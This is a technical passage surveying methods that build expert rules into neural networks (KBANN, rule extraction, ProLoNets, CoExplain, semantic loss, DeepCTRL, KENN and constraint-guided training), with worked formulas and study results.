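Both of their main experiments use DNA, represented as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where a protein binds to start reading the gene. The network takes 57 letters as input and predicts whether they contain a promoter. A colleague took the rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs "contact" and "conformation". Contact needs matching letters at two sites, about 35 and 10 positions before the gene, and conformation needs letters elsewhere that give the DNA the right twist.

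A splice junction is a boundary between DNA that the cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out. The network takes 60 letters of DNA as input and classifies them as one of two kinds of boundary or as neither. Towell and Shavlik locked the network's rules that merely define terms.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 106 | 3,190 (1,000 in most tests) |
| Accuracy of the original rules | 50% | 61% |
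| KBANN's error against a plain network's, few training examples | about 20 points lower | about 20 points lower |
| The same, largest training set | about 4 points lower | about 2 points higher |

The original rules were poor classifiers. The promoter rules required exact matches and recognized no promoters, so they were right only on the 53 sequences without one. The splice-junction rules recognized 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

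Training improved the rules a great deal. With 80 promoter examples, KBANN's error was 7.5%, compared with an estimated 11 or 12% for the plain network. KBANN also needed only about 15 promoter examples to come within five percentage points of its final error, while the plain network needed more than 50.

On splice junctions, the plain network overtook KBANN as the training set grew to nearly 2,400 examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons. The splice-junction rules contain few intermediate conclusions, so they give the network little to build on. The rules may also keep the network from reaching a very different and better solution. If the second reason is right, some of the human knowledge lasted long enough in training to hurt accuracy.

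Towell and Shavlik tested whether the gain on promoters came from the weights or only from the shape of the network. They kept all the links but replaced the weights and thresholds from the rules with random numbers. These networks made more errors than KBANN and did no better than a plain network. In another test, they started with plain networks that had links only to the letters that the rules mention. With no further links, these networks did worse than a plain network with every link. The best of these networks had 15% of the missing links added, but KBANN still made significantly fewer errors. So the starting weights mattered, and they did more than select the right inputs.

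### Reading the revised rules

After training, the promoter network had about 3,000 links, far too many to read. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extract rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Their M-of-N method works on each unit as follows:

1. Group links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
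3. Remove groups that can't change whether the unit is on, or that no training example needs.
4. Lock the remaining weights and retrain only the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the rule where possible, so that it needs no weights.

Towell and Shavlik give an example in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* of a unit Z with seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and the other four have weights close to 1.1. If only one of A, C and F is true, the total is at most $6.1 + 4 \times 1.1 = 10.5$, which is below the threshold. If two are true, they contribute 12.2, which is above it. The four weak links therefore never change the outcome, and the rule becomes "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F".

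An older approach lists every set of links that is enough to turn a unit on. Even with limits on the search, it produced 322 rules for promoters. The M-of-N method produced fewer rules than the biologists' original set, and the accuracy of its rules on new sequences was statistically indistinguishable from the network's.

The revised promoter rules drop conformation entirely. Other programs that revise rules also dropped it from this set, which suggests that it had little support in the data. The remaining rules accept partial matches. One inserted rule for the site near position −10 requires the six letters TATAAT. An extracted rule for that site gives 3 points for each letter that matches the pattern TAT··T and 1.8 points for each match with G and A in the gap, and it requires more than 10 points. A sequence can reach that total by matching all four letters outside the gap, or three of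 them plus one in the gap. The preferred letter in the fourth position has changed from A to G.

Some extracted rules also use letters as evidence against a promoter, which none of the inserted rules did. For example, one rule cannot hold if certain positions contain a C or a G.

Extracted rules are less useful for finding the network's mistakes. They matched the network's answer on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction examples, but on only 10% and 31% of those the network got wrong. A person who inspects the rules to learn why the network misclassified a sequence will often find that the rules classify it correctly.

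### Whether a unit still means what its label says

The extraction method labels each unit with the conclusion it stood for before training. The extracted rule "promoter if minus-35 and minus-10" therefore assumes that the minus-35 unit still detects the binding site near position −35. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik state that their inspection of trained networks confirms this assumption. In the 1993 paper, they say more cautiously that the units' meanings are "usually" quite stable, and they cite Sutton's 1986 doubt about whether this holds in general.

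The doubt is reasonable because nothing in the data ties a unit to its label, as in a concept model retrained without concept labels. The training examples record only whether a sequence contains a promoter, not whether it has a minus-35 site, and the weak links give the unit access to letters that the original rule didn't mention. The high agreement between the rules and the network doesn't show that the labels still fit, because it compares only their final answers, which can match even if a unit has the wrong label.

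A biologist can check much of this by eye in the promoter network. The units for the two sites take DNA letters directly as input, and the strong conditions in their extracted rules are still about the letters around positions −35 and −10. A unit that receives only the outputs of other units is harder to check, because its rule consists entirely of labels.

One could also measure how often a unit's output agrees with the original rule for its label. Low agreement isn't necessarily bad in KBANN, because the original minus-10 rules required exact matches and training improved them by making the unit respond to inexact ones. An expert would have to examine the cases where the unit and the rule differ to decide whether the unit has become better at detecting the site or now detects something else.

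### Starting from wrong rules

Since KBANN assumes imperfect rules, Towell and Shavlik tested how imperfect they can be by randomly damaging the promoter rules before building the network. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm. Even with one for every two original conditions, KBANN made fewer errors than a plain network. Adding random rules made almost no difference either. But this was an easy test, since a random rule with four conditions matches about one sequence in 256 and most of the added rules probably never applied.

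False statements did more damage. When Towell and Shavlik reversed 30% of the conditions, so that the rules required a letter to be absent when it should be present, KBANN did worse than the plain network. KBANN also lost its advantage once they deleted more than about 10% of the rules. They concluded that an expert should include anything that might be useful, but "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

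Towell and Shavlik's 1993 paper used artificial problems whose correct rules are known. These problems have 432 possible cases, each with six features. In the easier problem, any one of four simple rules is enough for a positive answer. Towell and Shavlik damaged these rules in five ways. The network eventually learned the correct answers every time, and the M-of-N method recovered exactly the original rules in four of the five.

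In the harder problem, the network must learn whether exactly two of six conditions hold. Seven of the 15 damaged versions left the network unable to learn even its training examples. Swapping a single correct condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. A plain network with random weights learned the same problem reliably when trained on 47% of the cases. The networks that failed got stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step increases the loss although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training would discard bad rules and that the network would then learn like a plain one.

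So training may never remove a bad rule. A rule that the data directly contradict, like the one for A above, can disappear in a few steps, but a slightly wrong rule can remain and prevent training from finding the right one.

An expert who retrains the network from scratch can correct the written rules first, but she loses everything the earlier training added. She could keep it by inserting the rules extracted from the trained network instead of the originals, since KBANN accepts conditions such as "6 of these 10".

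### Starting a reinforcement learner from a tree

KBANN needs examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions and receives rewards. If its weights start out random, it may try useless actions for a long time. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2021) start the program from an expert's decision tree and call the resulting models ProLoNets.

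Each node of the expert's tree becomes a soft split,

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(w \cdot x - c)\big),$$

where $w$ selects the input, $c$ is the expert's threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the split is. Each leaf holds a preference for every action. In a game where a cart has to balance a pole, an expert might write "if the pole leans right, push right". The program starts with this behaviour, and training then makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards than expected. It can change the inputs that a node uses, its threshold and the preferences in the leaves. A ProLoNet can also grow new nodes where a deeper tree would make more decisive choices.

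Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on pole balancing, a simulated moon landing and tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that ProLoNets outperformed ordinary networks. Untrained people could also supply the trees. In a study, their advice raised the expected reward by more than 80% over the comparison methods before the network was trained, and by more than 60% afterwards.

To test faulty advice, Silva and Gombolay randomly reversed the signs of some node weights, thresholds and leaf values before training. The damaged trees could still learn, but the results varied by task and were generally worse than those from an intact tree. As with KBANN, a partly wrong start can be workable. But rewards only measure how well the program plays, so a high final reward doesn't show whether the tree has kept the expert's advice or replaced most of it.

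### Parsing a user's tree into a network

KBANN and ProLoNets take the expert's rules once, at the start. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system in which the user and the training program take turns. The user writes or edits a decision tree, the program converts it into a network and trains it, and the user sees the result as a new tree, which they can accept or change.

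Before building the system, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students edit decision trees with a simple tool. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even though a tree they had received as a guide was more accurate. They had trouble choosing thresholds and wanted suggestions for improving the tree without giving up their own version.

CoExplain's translation differs from KBANN's. A node that tests whether $x_1 \geq \tau_1$ becomes two units, one for "true" and one for "false":

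$$\sigma(x_1 - \tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\tau_1 - x_1).$$

A path through the tree requires several conditions to be true at once. The network combines two conditions with truth values $p$ and $q$ as $\max(0,\, p+q-1)$. If several paths lead to the same answer, it adds their values and caps the sum at 1. The network also has spare units with zero weights, which serve the same purpose as KBANN's weak links.

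This translation is exact for hard conditions, but the sigmoids make it approximate near the thresholds, although Chen and colleagues describe it as exact. For example, a tree might predict high income if $x_1 \geq \tau_1$ and $x_2 \geq \tau_2$, and low income otherwise. If both values lie 0.5 above their thresholds, the tree predicts high income. In the network, each condition has a truth value of 0.62, so the path to "high" gets $0.62 + 0.62 - 1 = 0.24$. The path to "low" through the first node gets 0.38, so the network predicts low income. The user's rule can therefore fail for some borderline cases before training begins. Sharper sigmoids would make such cases rarer.

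### Refining thresholds and reorganizing the tree

Users can ask CoExplain for two kinds of improvement. The cautious kind changes only thresholds. The program locks all other parameters and runs gradient descent on the data, so "$x_1 \geq 5$" might become "$x_1 \geq 5.5$". Users can also lock individual thresholds. The tree keeps its shape, and answers can change only for cases between an old threshold and its new value, apart from the borderline cases above.

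Participants in the later study liked these threshold changes when the changes were small or when they didn't know the normal range themselves, as with maximum heart rate. But one participant noticed that the program had changed the cholesterol threshold a great deal, while barely changing the one for blood pressure, and he didn't think the new cholesterol value was correct. A threshold could even move past all the data, so that its condition would still appear in the tree but no longer affect any case.

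The other kind of improvement can reorganize the whole tree. All the parameters become trainable, including those of the spare units, so the network can add conditions, drop them or change their order. The network then no longer corresponds to a tree, so the program fits a new decision tree to its predictions and shows the user that tree's rules. In the study, the fitted trees gave the same answer as their networks in 96.5% to 97.5% of cases.

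To keep the new tree close to the user's, CoExplain adds two penalties to the loss on the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}.$$

The behaviour term increases when the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. The topology term depends on the tree edit distance, the number of nodes that someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn one tree into the other. This distance is a count with no slope, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. CoExplain trains an additional model that uses the network's parameters to estimate the distance, and includes this estimate in the loss. Users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders, labelled as similarity of predictions and similarity of structure.

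KBANN's penalty measures how far the weights have moved, which means little to most users. CoExplain's two penalties, a behaviour term and an edit distance, measure things that a user can see, but neither protects a particular rule. Losing a narrow exception barely changes the behaviour term or overall accuracy, and the edit distance counts the deletion of an important node the same as the deletion of a trivial one. CoExplain does let users mark rules that they want to keep. Chen and colleagues considered locking these rules during a reorganization but thought that this could reduce accuracy too much, so changes to marked rules only count more heavily in the edit distance.

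### The 43-person study

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30, who predicted income, house prices and heart disease. They split the income and heart disease data by gender and the house data by age. They then trained the model on one part of each dataset and gave participants guideline rules based on the other, so that what the model had learned would conflict with what the participants knew.

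Fifteen participants could only read the model's tree. Fourteen could edit the tree by hand, and another fourteen used CoExplain.

| Average result | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's part of the data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline part | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline rules | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
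| Number of edits by the user | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | none | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time in minutes | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Compared with manual editing, CoExplain recovered about half of the accuracy that the model had lost on its own part of the data. Its trees were about twice as far from the guideline rules as the manually edited trees, but still much closer than the original model's tree. They were slightly more accurate on the guideline part, though the overall effect of the interface on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant and differed strongly between tasks. On average, then, the extra changes to the structure don't seem to have undone the behaviour the participants wanted.

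Participants also predicted the model's answers for 20 cases per task, first without seeing the tree and then with it. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

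Chen and colleagues attribute the better predictions to active learning, since people remember what they produce themselves. A simpler explanation, based on the study design, is that people in the editing groups predicted a model that now followed rules they had written or approved, while the read-only group had learned guideline rules that conflicted with the model. The design also explains the difference in accuracy on the guideline part, because nobody could edit the read-only model to bring it closer to the guidelines.

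The study provides less evidence about whether the penalties work, because it had no group that used CoExplain without them and each participant chose their own settings. One participant set structural similarity to its lowest value because he saw no need for the program to keep his structure. Another kept both sliders high so that the tree would still use an attribute he believed in. The edit distances in the table are also measured from the guideline rules, so they don't show how much of each participant's own tree survived.

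Users also affected what survived, because they could reject any suggestion. They accepted 89.74% of the program's edits. Some objected when it removed features they considered important, such as the number of bedrooms in a house. Others deferred to the program, including one who noticed that it kept excluding the age of the house and decided to follow its suggestion.

For example, one participant's first income tree was 66.02% accurate, and the program's four edits raised this to 71.77%. He accepted them and then made his own changes, which lowered accuracy to 68.64%. Retraining raised it to 71.89%. His second round of changes also lowered accuracy, but further training brought the final tree to 73.77%.

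### Editing rules or labelling examples

The participants could also have conveyed their knowledge by labelling examples. Chen and colleagues simulated this for heart disease by letting the guideline tree label some of the 460 cases and training the original model further on them. The model matched CoExplain's results only after 148 labels. At 6.6 seconds per label, that would take a person about 16 minutes, against 3.36 minutes of editing. The comparison favours editing somewhat, because the labelling time is an estimate from other work and the editing time excludes the time participants spent learning the guideline rules.

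The trees in the study had at most four levels and 16 leaves. For a larger test, Chen and colleagues converted a textbook's nine-step procedure for reading electrocardiograms into nine linked networks and trained them on 21,837 recordings. The trained networks were 92.02% accurate across 21 diagnoses, but most patients have only a few of these, so a model can score high by mostly answering "no". The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients with a diagnosis above those without it, is a better guide. It was 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues give no result for the same networks without the textbook rules, so the rules' contribution is unknown.

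## Penalties for breaking a rule

Starting weights give a rule no protection once training begins. A penalty makes the rule part of the loss, so it affects every gradient step. The usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures the error on the data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}$ measures how badly the model's answers break the rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts. KBANN's optional penalty tied weights to their starting values, whereas this one leaves the weights free and acts on the answers.

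The method needs only a gradient, so it works for soft trees, rule sets and additive models. However, the experiments below all use ordinary neural networks, where a person can read the rule but not the model.

### Measuring how far an answer breaks a rule

Some rules limit a quantity that the program can compute from the prediction. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) predict the motion of a double pendulum with friction. Friction removes energy, so the predicted next state should never have more energy than the current one. The penalty is the excess, $\max(E_{\text{next}} - E_{\text{now}},\, 0)$. If the current state has an energy of 7.4 and the predicted state has 7.5, the penalty is 0.1. If the predicted state has 7.3, the penalty and its slope are both zero.

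Other rules, such as "higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease", can only be checked by comparing two predictions. Seo and colleagues therefore copy a patient's record, raise the blood pressure in the copy and run the model on both. If the predicted risk is 0.40 for the original and 0.37 for the copy, the penalty is 0.03.

A program can also penalize the slope of the output with respect to a feature. Repetto (2021) did this in *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning* to predict bankruptcy among 5,910 Polish firms. He multiplies each slope by a number between −1 and 1 that encodes the expected direction, with 0 where nothing is known. His formula has no cut-off at zero, so it keeps rewarding steeper slopes even after the direction is right. Networks trained with neither this penalty nor one on large weights did poorly, and those trained with both did much better.

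### Semantic loss

Logical rules need another step, because "true" and "false" have no slope. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability that the rule holds. Suppose a model has several yes-or-no outputs with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. If one draws each output at random with its own probability, the result is a list $v$ of ones and zeros. The semantic loss of a rule $R$ is the negative logarithm of the chance that this list satisfies $R$:

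$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\log \sum_{v \text{ satisfying } R}\;\; \prod_{i:\,v_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,v_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

Take the rule that an image belongs to exactly one of three classes, and suppose the model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of exactly one "yes" is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.488,$$

so the loss is 0.72. With outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the chance is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. Neither calculation uses the correct class, so images without labels can also contribute to training. With this rule, Xu and colleagues came close to the best results of the time on classification with few labels. Their loss also made networks much better at predicting structured answers such as rankings and paths. But the rule only discourages indecision. A model that is confident in the wrong class gets the same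 low loss.

The rule "every dog is an animal" forbids only one combination of answers, "dog" without "animal". If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.6, the forbidden combination has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and the loss is $-\log 0.64 = 0.45$. The slope of the loss is −1.41 for "animal" and 0.63 for "dog", so a gradient step raises the probability of "animal" and lowers that of "dog". Training can therefore reduce the penalty for an if-then rule partly by lowering the predicted probability of the "if" part. This may not be what the rule's writer wanted when the model has to predict the condition too, such as whether a bone spur is present.

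The main alternative is fuzzy logic, which treats the outputs as degrees of truth and computes the truth of the whole rule from them. In one common version, "if A then B" is fully true whenever B is at least as true as A. If "dog" and "animal" are both at 0.5, the fuzzy penalty is zero, whereas the semantic loss is $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$. The semantic loss is stricter here because it treats the two outputs as independent. It depends only on which combinations of outputs the rule allows, so rewording a rule without changing its logic doesn't change the loss. However, computing the semantic loss directly can require summing up to $2^n$ terms.

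If the condition depends only on the inputs and the required answer is "negative", the calculation is much simpler. The chance that the rule holds is $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a positive answer, and the loss is $-\log(1-p)$.

### A compromise that lasts as long as the penalty

Suppose such a rule covers a region where a share $q$ of the training labels is positive. If the model can choose one probability $p$ for the whole region, its average loss there is

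$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) - \lambda \log(1-p).$$

The slope is

$$-\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q+\lambda}{1-p}.$$

Setting it to zero gives $q(1-p) = (1-q+\lambda)\,p$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $q = 0.3$, the model predicts 0.3 without a penalty, 0.15 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.03 at $\lambda = 9$. No finite $\lambda$ brings the prediction to zero. The penalty has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ made-up negative records for every real record. At $\lambda = 9$, ten records with three positives have the same effect as a hundred records with three positives and no penalty.

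A much weaker penalty is enough if only the yes-or-no answer matters. The prediction falls below 0.5 once $\lambda$ exceeds $2q - 1$, so even if 90% of the labels contradict the rule, the model's answer follows the rule for any $\lambda$ above 0.8.

If someone retrains the model to convergence without the penalty, the prediction returns to 0.3, whether they continue from the current parameters or start from scratch. Continued training can do this quickly. If the region has its own parameter for the log-odds of a positive answer, as a leaf of a tree might, the prediction rises from 0.03 to above 0.15 in 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. If the penalty stays in the loss, both kinds of retraining end at 0.03 as long as the data stay the same, but new data with $q = 0.6$ would double the prediction to 0.06.

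If the data instead contain no cases in the region, the program can still compute the penalty on made-up inputs that meet the condition. No labels there oppose the penalty, so the prediction moves toward zero. After the penalty is removed, there are still no labels in the region to pull the prediction back, but training on other inputs can still change it through shared parameters.

The compromise also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the rule is "$p$ must not exceed 0.05" and the penalty is $\lambda \max(p - 0.05,\, 0)$. With $q = 0.3$, raising $p$ at the limit reduces the data loss at a rate of about 5.3. Any $\lambda$ above this holds the prediction at exactly 0.05, while a smaller one lets it rise above the limit. To choose $\lambda$ in advance, a person would have to know how strongly the data will conflict with the rule.

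### Choosing the strength of a rule

Many teams choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out records. This defeats the rule's purpose if an expert added it because the records are wrong. In the example, held-out records from the same source also have 30% positives, so the most accurate prediction is 0.3 and accuracy is highest with $\lambda = 0$.

Seo and colleagues let the user choose the strength after training instead. In their method, DeepCTRL, one part of the network processes the input for the rule and another processes it for the task. The program multiplies the first part's output by a number $\alpha$ and the second part's by $1-\alpha$, and passes both to a shared final part. The loss is

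$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\rho$ puts the two losses on a similar scale at the start. The program draws a new $\alpha$ for each batch, usually close to 0 or 1. After training, the user can set $\alpha$ to any value without retraining.

On the pendulum, more than 90% of predictions on the validation data obeyed the energy rule when $\alpha$ was above 0.6. On the test data, 80.2% did, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary penalty with $\lambda$ tuned to the same validation target. Predictions on the validation data were most accurate at $\alpha = 0.2$, but only about 60% of them obeyed the rule at that setting. A real pendulum with friction always obeys it. One likely reason for the violations is that energy changes little in a single time step, so a small prediction error can turn a slight loss into a slight gain.

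Seo and colleagues also tested a rule that often fails, "sales fall when the price rises". They trained a model on shop items whose sales clearly followed the rule, then applied it to items whose sales followed the rule only weakly. With $\alpha$ tuned for the new items, the average error was 0.045, compared with 0.050 for a network trained without the rule. For items whose sales tended to rise with the price, the best setting was $\alpha = 0$.

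In a third test, they trained on heart patients who mostly broke the blood pressure rule and then moved to patients who mostly followed it. The error fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose to 1. But they had sorted the patients by whether each diagnosis matched the rule, which nobody could do for new patients. A hospital would need another way to know that the rule had become more reliable.

They did not test what happens to the rule under continued training. If someone continues with the task loss alone and $\alpha$ fixed at 0, the rule part gets no gradient, because the model multiplies that part's output by zero. Only weight decay and momentum could change its parameters. The shared final part would still change, and could respond differently when a user raises $\alpha$ again.

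KENN (Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks) lets the data choose the strength. Daniele and Serafini (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks*, add a final layer that adjusts the network's outputs to satisfy each rule better. The layer acts on the score $z_i$ of each output before the sigmoid:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(z_i + \sum_c w_c\,\delta_{c,i}\Big),$$

where $\delta_{c,i}$ is the change that rule $c$ calls for and $w_c$ is the rule's weight. Suppose "dog" has a score of 2 and "animal" a score of 0, which means probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. The rule "not a dog, or an animal" has two parts, and KENN mostly strengthens the one that is closer to being true. Here it adds 0.88 to "animal" and subtracts 0.12 from "dog". With a weight of 1, "animal" rises to 0.71 and "dog" falls only to 0.87. With a weight of 0, nothing changes.

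Training uses the task loss to adjust the rule weights along with the rest of the network, so a rule's weight can fall to zero if the data contradict it. Daniele and Serafini present this as protection against wrong rules. It does protect against them when the rule is a rule of thumb, but it is the wrong behaviour for a rule that corrects bad records. In the region with 30% positives, a KENN network trained to convergence would predict 0.3, because its loss has no term that rewards following the rule.

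KENN is slightly easier to interpret than the other methods here because each rule's weight shows how strongly the final layer applies that rule. But the network underneath is still opaque, and it can learn to raise a score by exactly as much as the final layer lowers it, so a large weight doesn't prove that the final answers follow the rule.

In the 2019 experiments, KENN used rules that people had written and outperformed earlier methods at recognizing relationships between objects in images. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) extended KENN to rules that link several items, such as "friends of smokers smoke". On Citeseer, a standard dataset of linked documents, it outperformed two other methods that combine learning with logic, one of which uses a fuzzy penalty. *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* (2022) notes that when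 several rules mention the same output, the layer adds their changes together, so the result may satisfy the rules only partly.

### Pushing harder than the data

An ordinary penalty settles where its slope and the slope of the task loss cancel, which can be a point that still breaks the rule. Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, avoid this by changing the gradient step itself. While the model breaks a constraint, the step for its weights $w$ is

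$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla\mathcal{L} + 1.5\, d\, \max\{\varepsilon,\, \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert\}\big).$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the task loss, $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert$ is its length and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The vector $d$ has length 1, and subtracting it moves the weights toward satisfying the constraint. If the gradient has length 0.4, the constraint term has length 0.6, so the step moves toward satisfying the constraint even when the two directly oppose each other. The constraint term disappears once the model satisfies the constraint.

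If the steps are small enough, this would hold the prediction near the limit of 0.05 in the earlier example, whatever share of the labels is positive. There is no need to guess a large enough $\lambda$, because the push toward the limit grows with the data's pull away from it. The constraints also only need to provide a direction, not a slope.

Van Baelen and Karsmakers prove that, with suitable step sizes, the weights converge to the edge or the inside of the set of weights that satisfy every constraint on the training examples. The proof assumes that the direction $d$ follows the shortest path to that set, which is hard to compute for a real network. They note that other directions can also work.

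They tested the method on two small problems with 200 training examples each. In one, the network predicts the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, and the lowest must not exceed the highest. In the other, it predicts a family's expenses, and their total must not exceed the family's income. Both problems also have upper and lower limits on the predictions. The table shows averages over four random starts.

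| | Temperature: squared error | Temperature: constraints met | Expenses: squared error | Expenses: constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.7441 | 74.90% | 0.0012 | 98.69% |
| Fuzzy penalty | 0.0129 | 99.52% | 0.0066 | 95.87% |
| Constraint-guided steps | 0.0079 | 99.96% | 0.0017 | 99.89% |

On the expenses problem, the fuzzy penalty led to more violations than using no constraints. Constraint-guided steps led to the fewest violations on both problems. The temperature error without constraints was large because training went badly from some random starts, so four runs give little information about its typical size. Van Baelen and Karsmakers don't state which part of the data the percentages describe, but whichever it is, the networks still broke some constraints.

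This method also protects a rule only while the method is in use. If the next team switches to ordinary gradient descent, nothing prevents training from breaking the rule to fit the data.

### Constraining an average curve

Sometimes an expert knows the general shape of an effect but not the answer for any particular case. For example, concrete gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly like the logarithm of its age. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) turns this kind of knowledge into a penalty.

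The partial dependence of a model on a feature is its average prediction when that feature takes a given value. To find it for concrete that is 28 days old, the program sets the age in every training record to 28 days, leaves the other ingredients as they are and averages the predictions:

$$PD(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_k,\, x_{-k}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $x_k$ is the chosen value and $x_{-k}^{(i)}$ contains the other features of record $i$. The total loss is

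$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(PD(x_k^{(j)}) - h(x_k^{(j)})\big)^2,$$

where $h$ is the expert's curve and the $M$ values $x_k^{(j)}$ are the points at which the program compares the two. For concrete, $h(\text{age}) = \phi_0 \ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1$. The expert supplies only the logarithm, and training estimates $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$. The program trains the network for 50 passes through the data, updates the curve to fit the network better and then repeats both steps.

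Claes and colleagues trained on 100, 50 or 25 concrete samples. The penalty reduced errors, especially with the smallest training sets, but the advantage disappeared with 100 samples. On an artificial problem where one feature's effect multiplies another's, constrained networks trained on 50 examples were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, unconstrained networks trained on 300.

They also tried a wrong curve for concrete, a square root instead of a logarithm. With training samples of all ages, this was no better than no penalty. But they chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data, with 0.25 as the smallest option, so the test doesn't show how much harm a strong penalty with a wrong curve could do.

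A person can read the partial dependence curve, but the network it summarizes remains opaque. The curve can also hide violations, because it is an average. Suppose a higher dose raises the risk by 0.2 in half the patients and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. The average rises by 0.05, so the curve satisfies the rule "risk never falls as dose rises" even though the model breaks it for half the patients. Claes and colleagues recognize that opposite effects can cancel and suggest that future work penalize the curves of individual cases.

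An additive model without pair terms avoids this problem. The partial dependence on a feature is that feature's own curve plus a constant, so the penalty would act directly on the curve a person reads, and the feature's effect is the same for every case.

### Inputs that the penalty never reaches

A penalty acts only at the inputs where the program computes it, so a low penalty on the training data doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rule elsewhere. The drop from above 90% to 80.2% for the pendulum shows this.

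Claes and colleagues tested this by training only on concrete up to 15 days old and then predicting the strength of older concrete. When they compared the two curves only at ages in the training data, the network did not follow the logarithm beyond 15 days and was no better than an unconstrained one. When they compared them at evenly spaced ages across the full range, the error on older concrete was much lower, close to that of networks trained on all ages. Even the square root helped a great deal here. They found the same contrast when predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from alkalinity, where a penalty at recorded values gave the worst results. Evenly spaced points are easy to add because the penalty doesn't require measured strengths or acidities.

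The training data may contain too few examples of a rare case to help a model learn a rule about it. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *A view to a KILL*, trained a network to classify poker hands, using the exact definition of each hand as a rule. During training, an extra layer replaces each output $y_i$ with $y_i(1 + c_i)$, where the penalty $c_i$ is 0 if the cards fit the definition of hand $i$ and rises to 1 if they clearly don't. If the network gives "flush" 0.4 for cards of mixed suits, the layer can double this to 0.8, which makes the error larger and the correction stronger. The layer is removed after training.

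With 25,010 training hands and a million test hands, the rules raised overall accuracy from 96.2% to 97.8%. The table shows the average accuracy over 30 runs for some of the hands.

| Hand | Training examples | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 10,599 | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Two pairs | 1,206 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Straight | 93 | 41.5% | 50.9% |
| Flush | 54 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full house | 36 | 62.8% | 69.0% |
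| Four of a kind | 6 | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Straight flush | 5 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The network had an exact definition of a flush but still missed nearly all flushes. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because full houses were rarer and the network's results on them improved. Magnini and colleagues suspect that the network learned to rely mainly on the cards' ranks, since suits matter in only about 0.26% of the training hands. They also point out that a rule has no effect if its class has no training examples. Since the definition can label any hand, an obvious remedy would be to generate thousands of flushes and train on those too.

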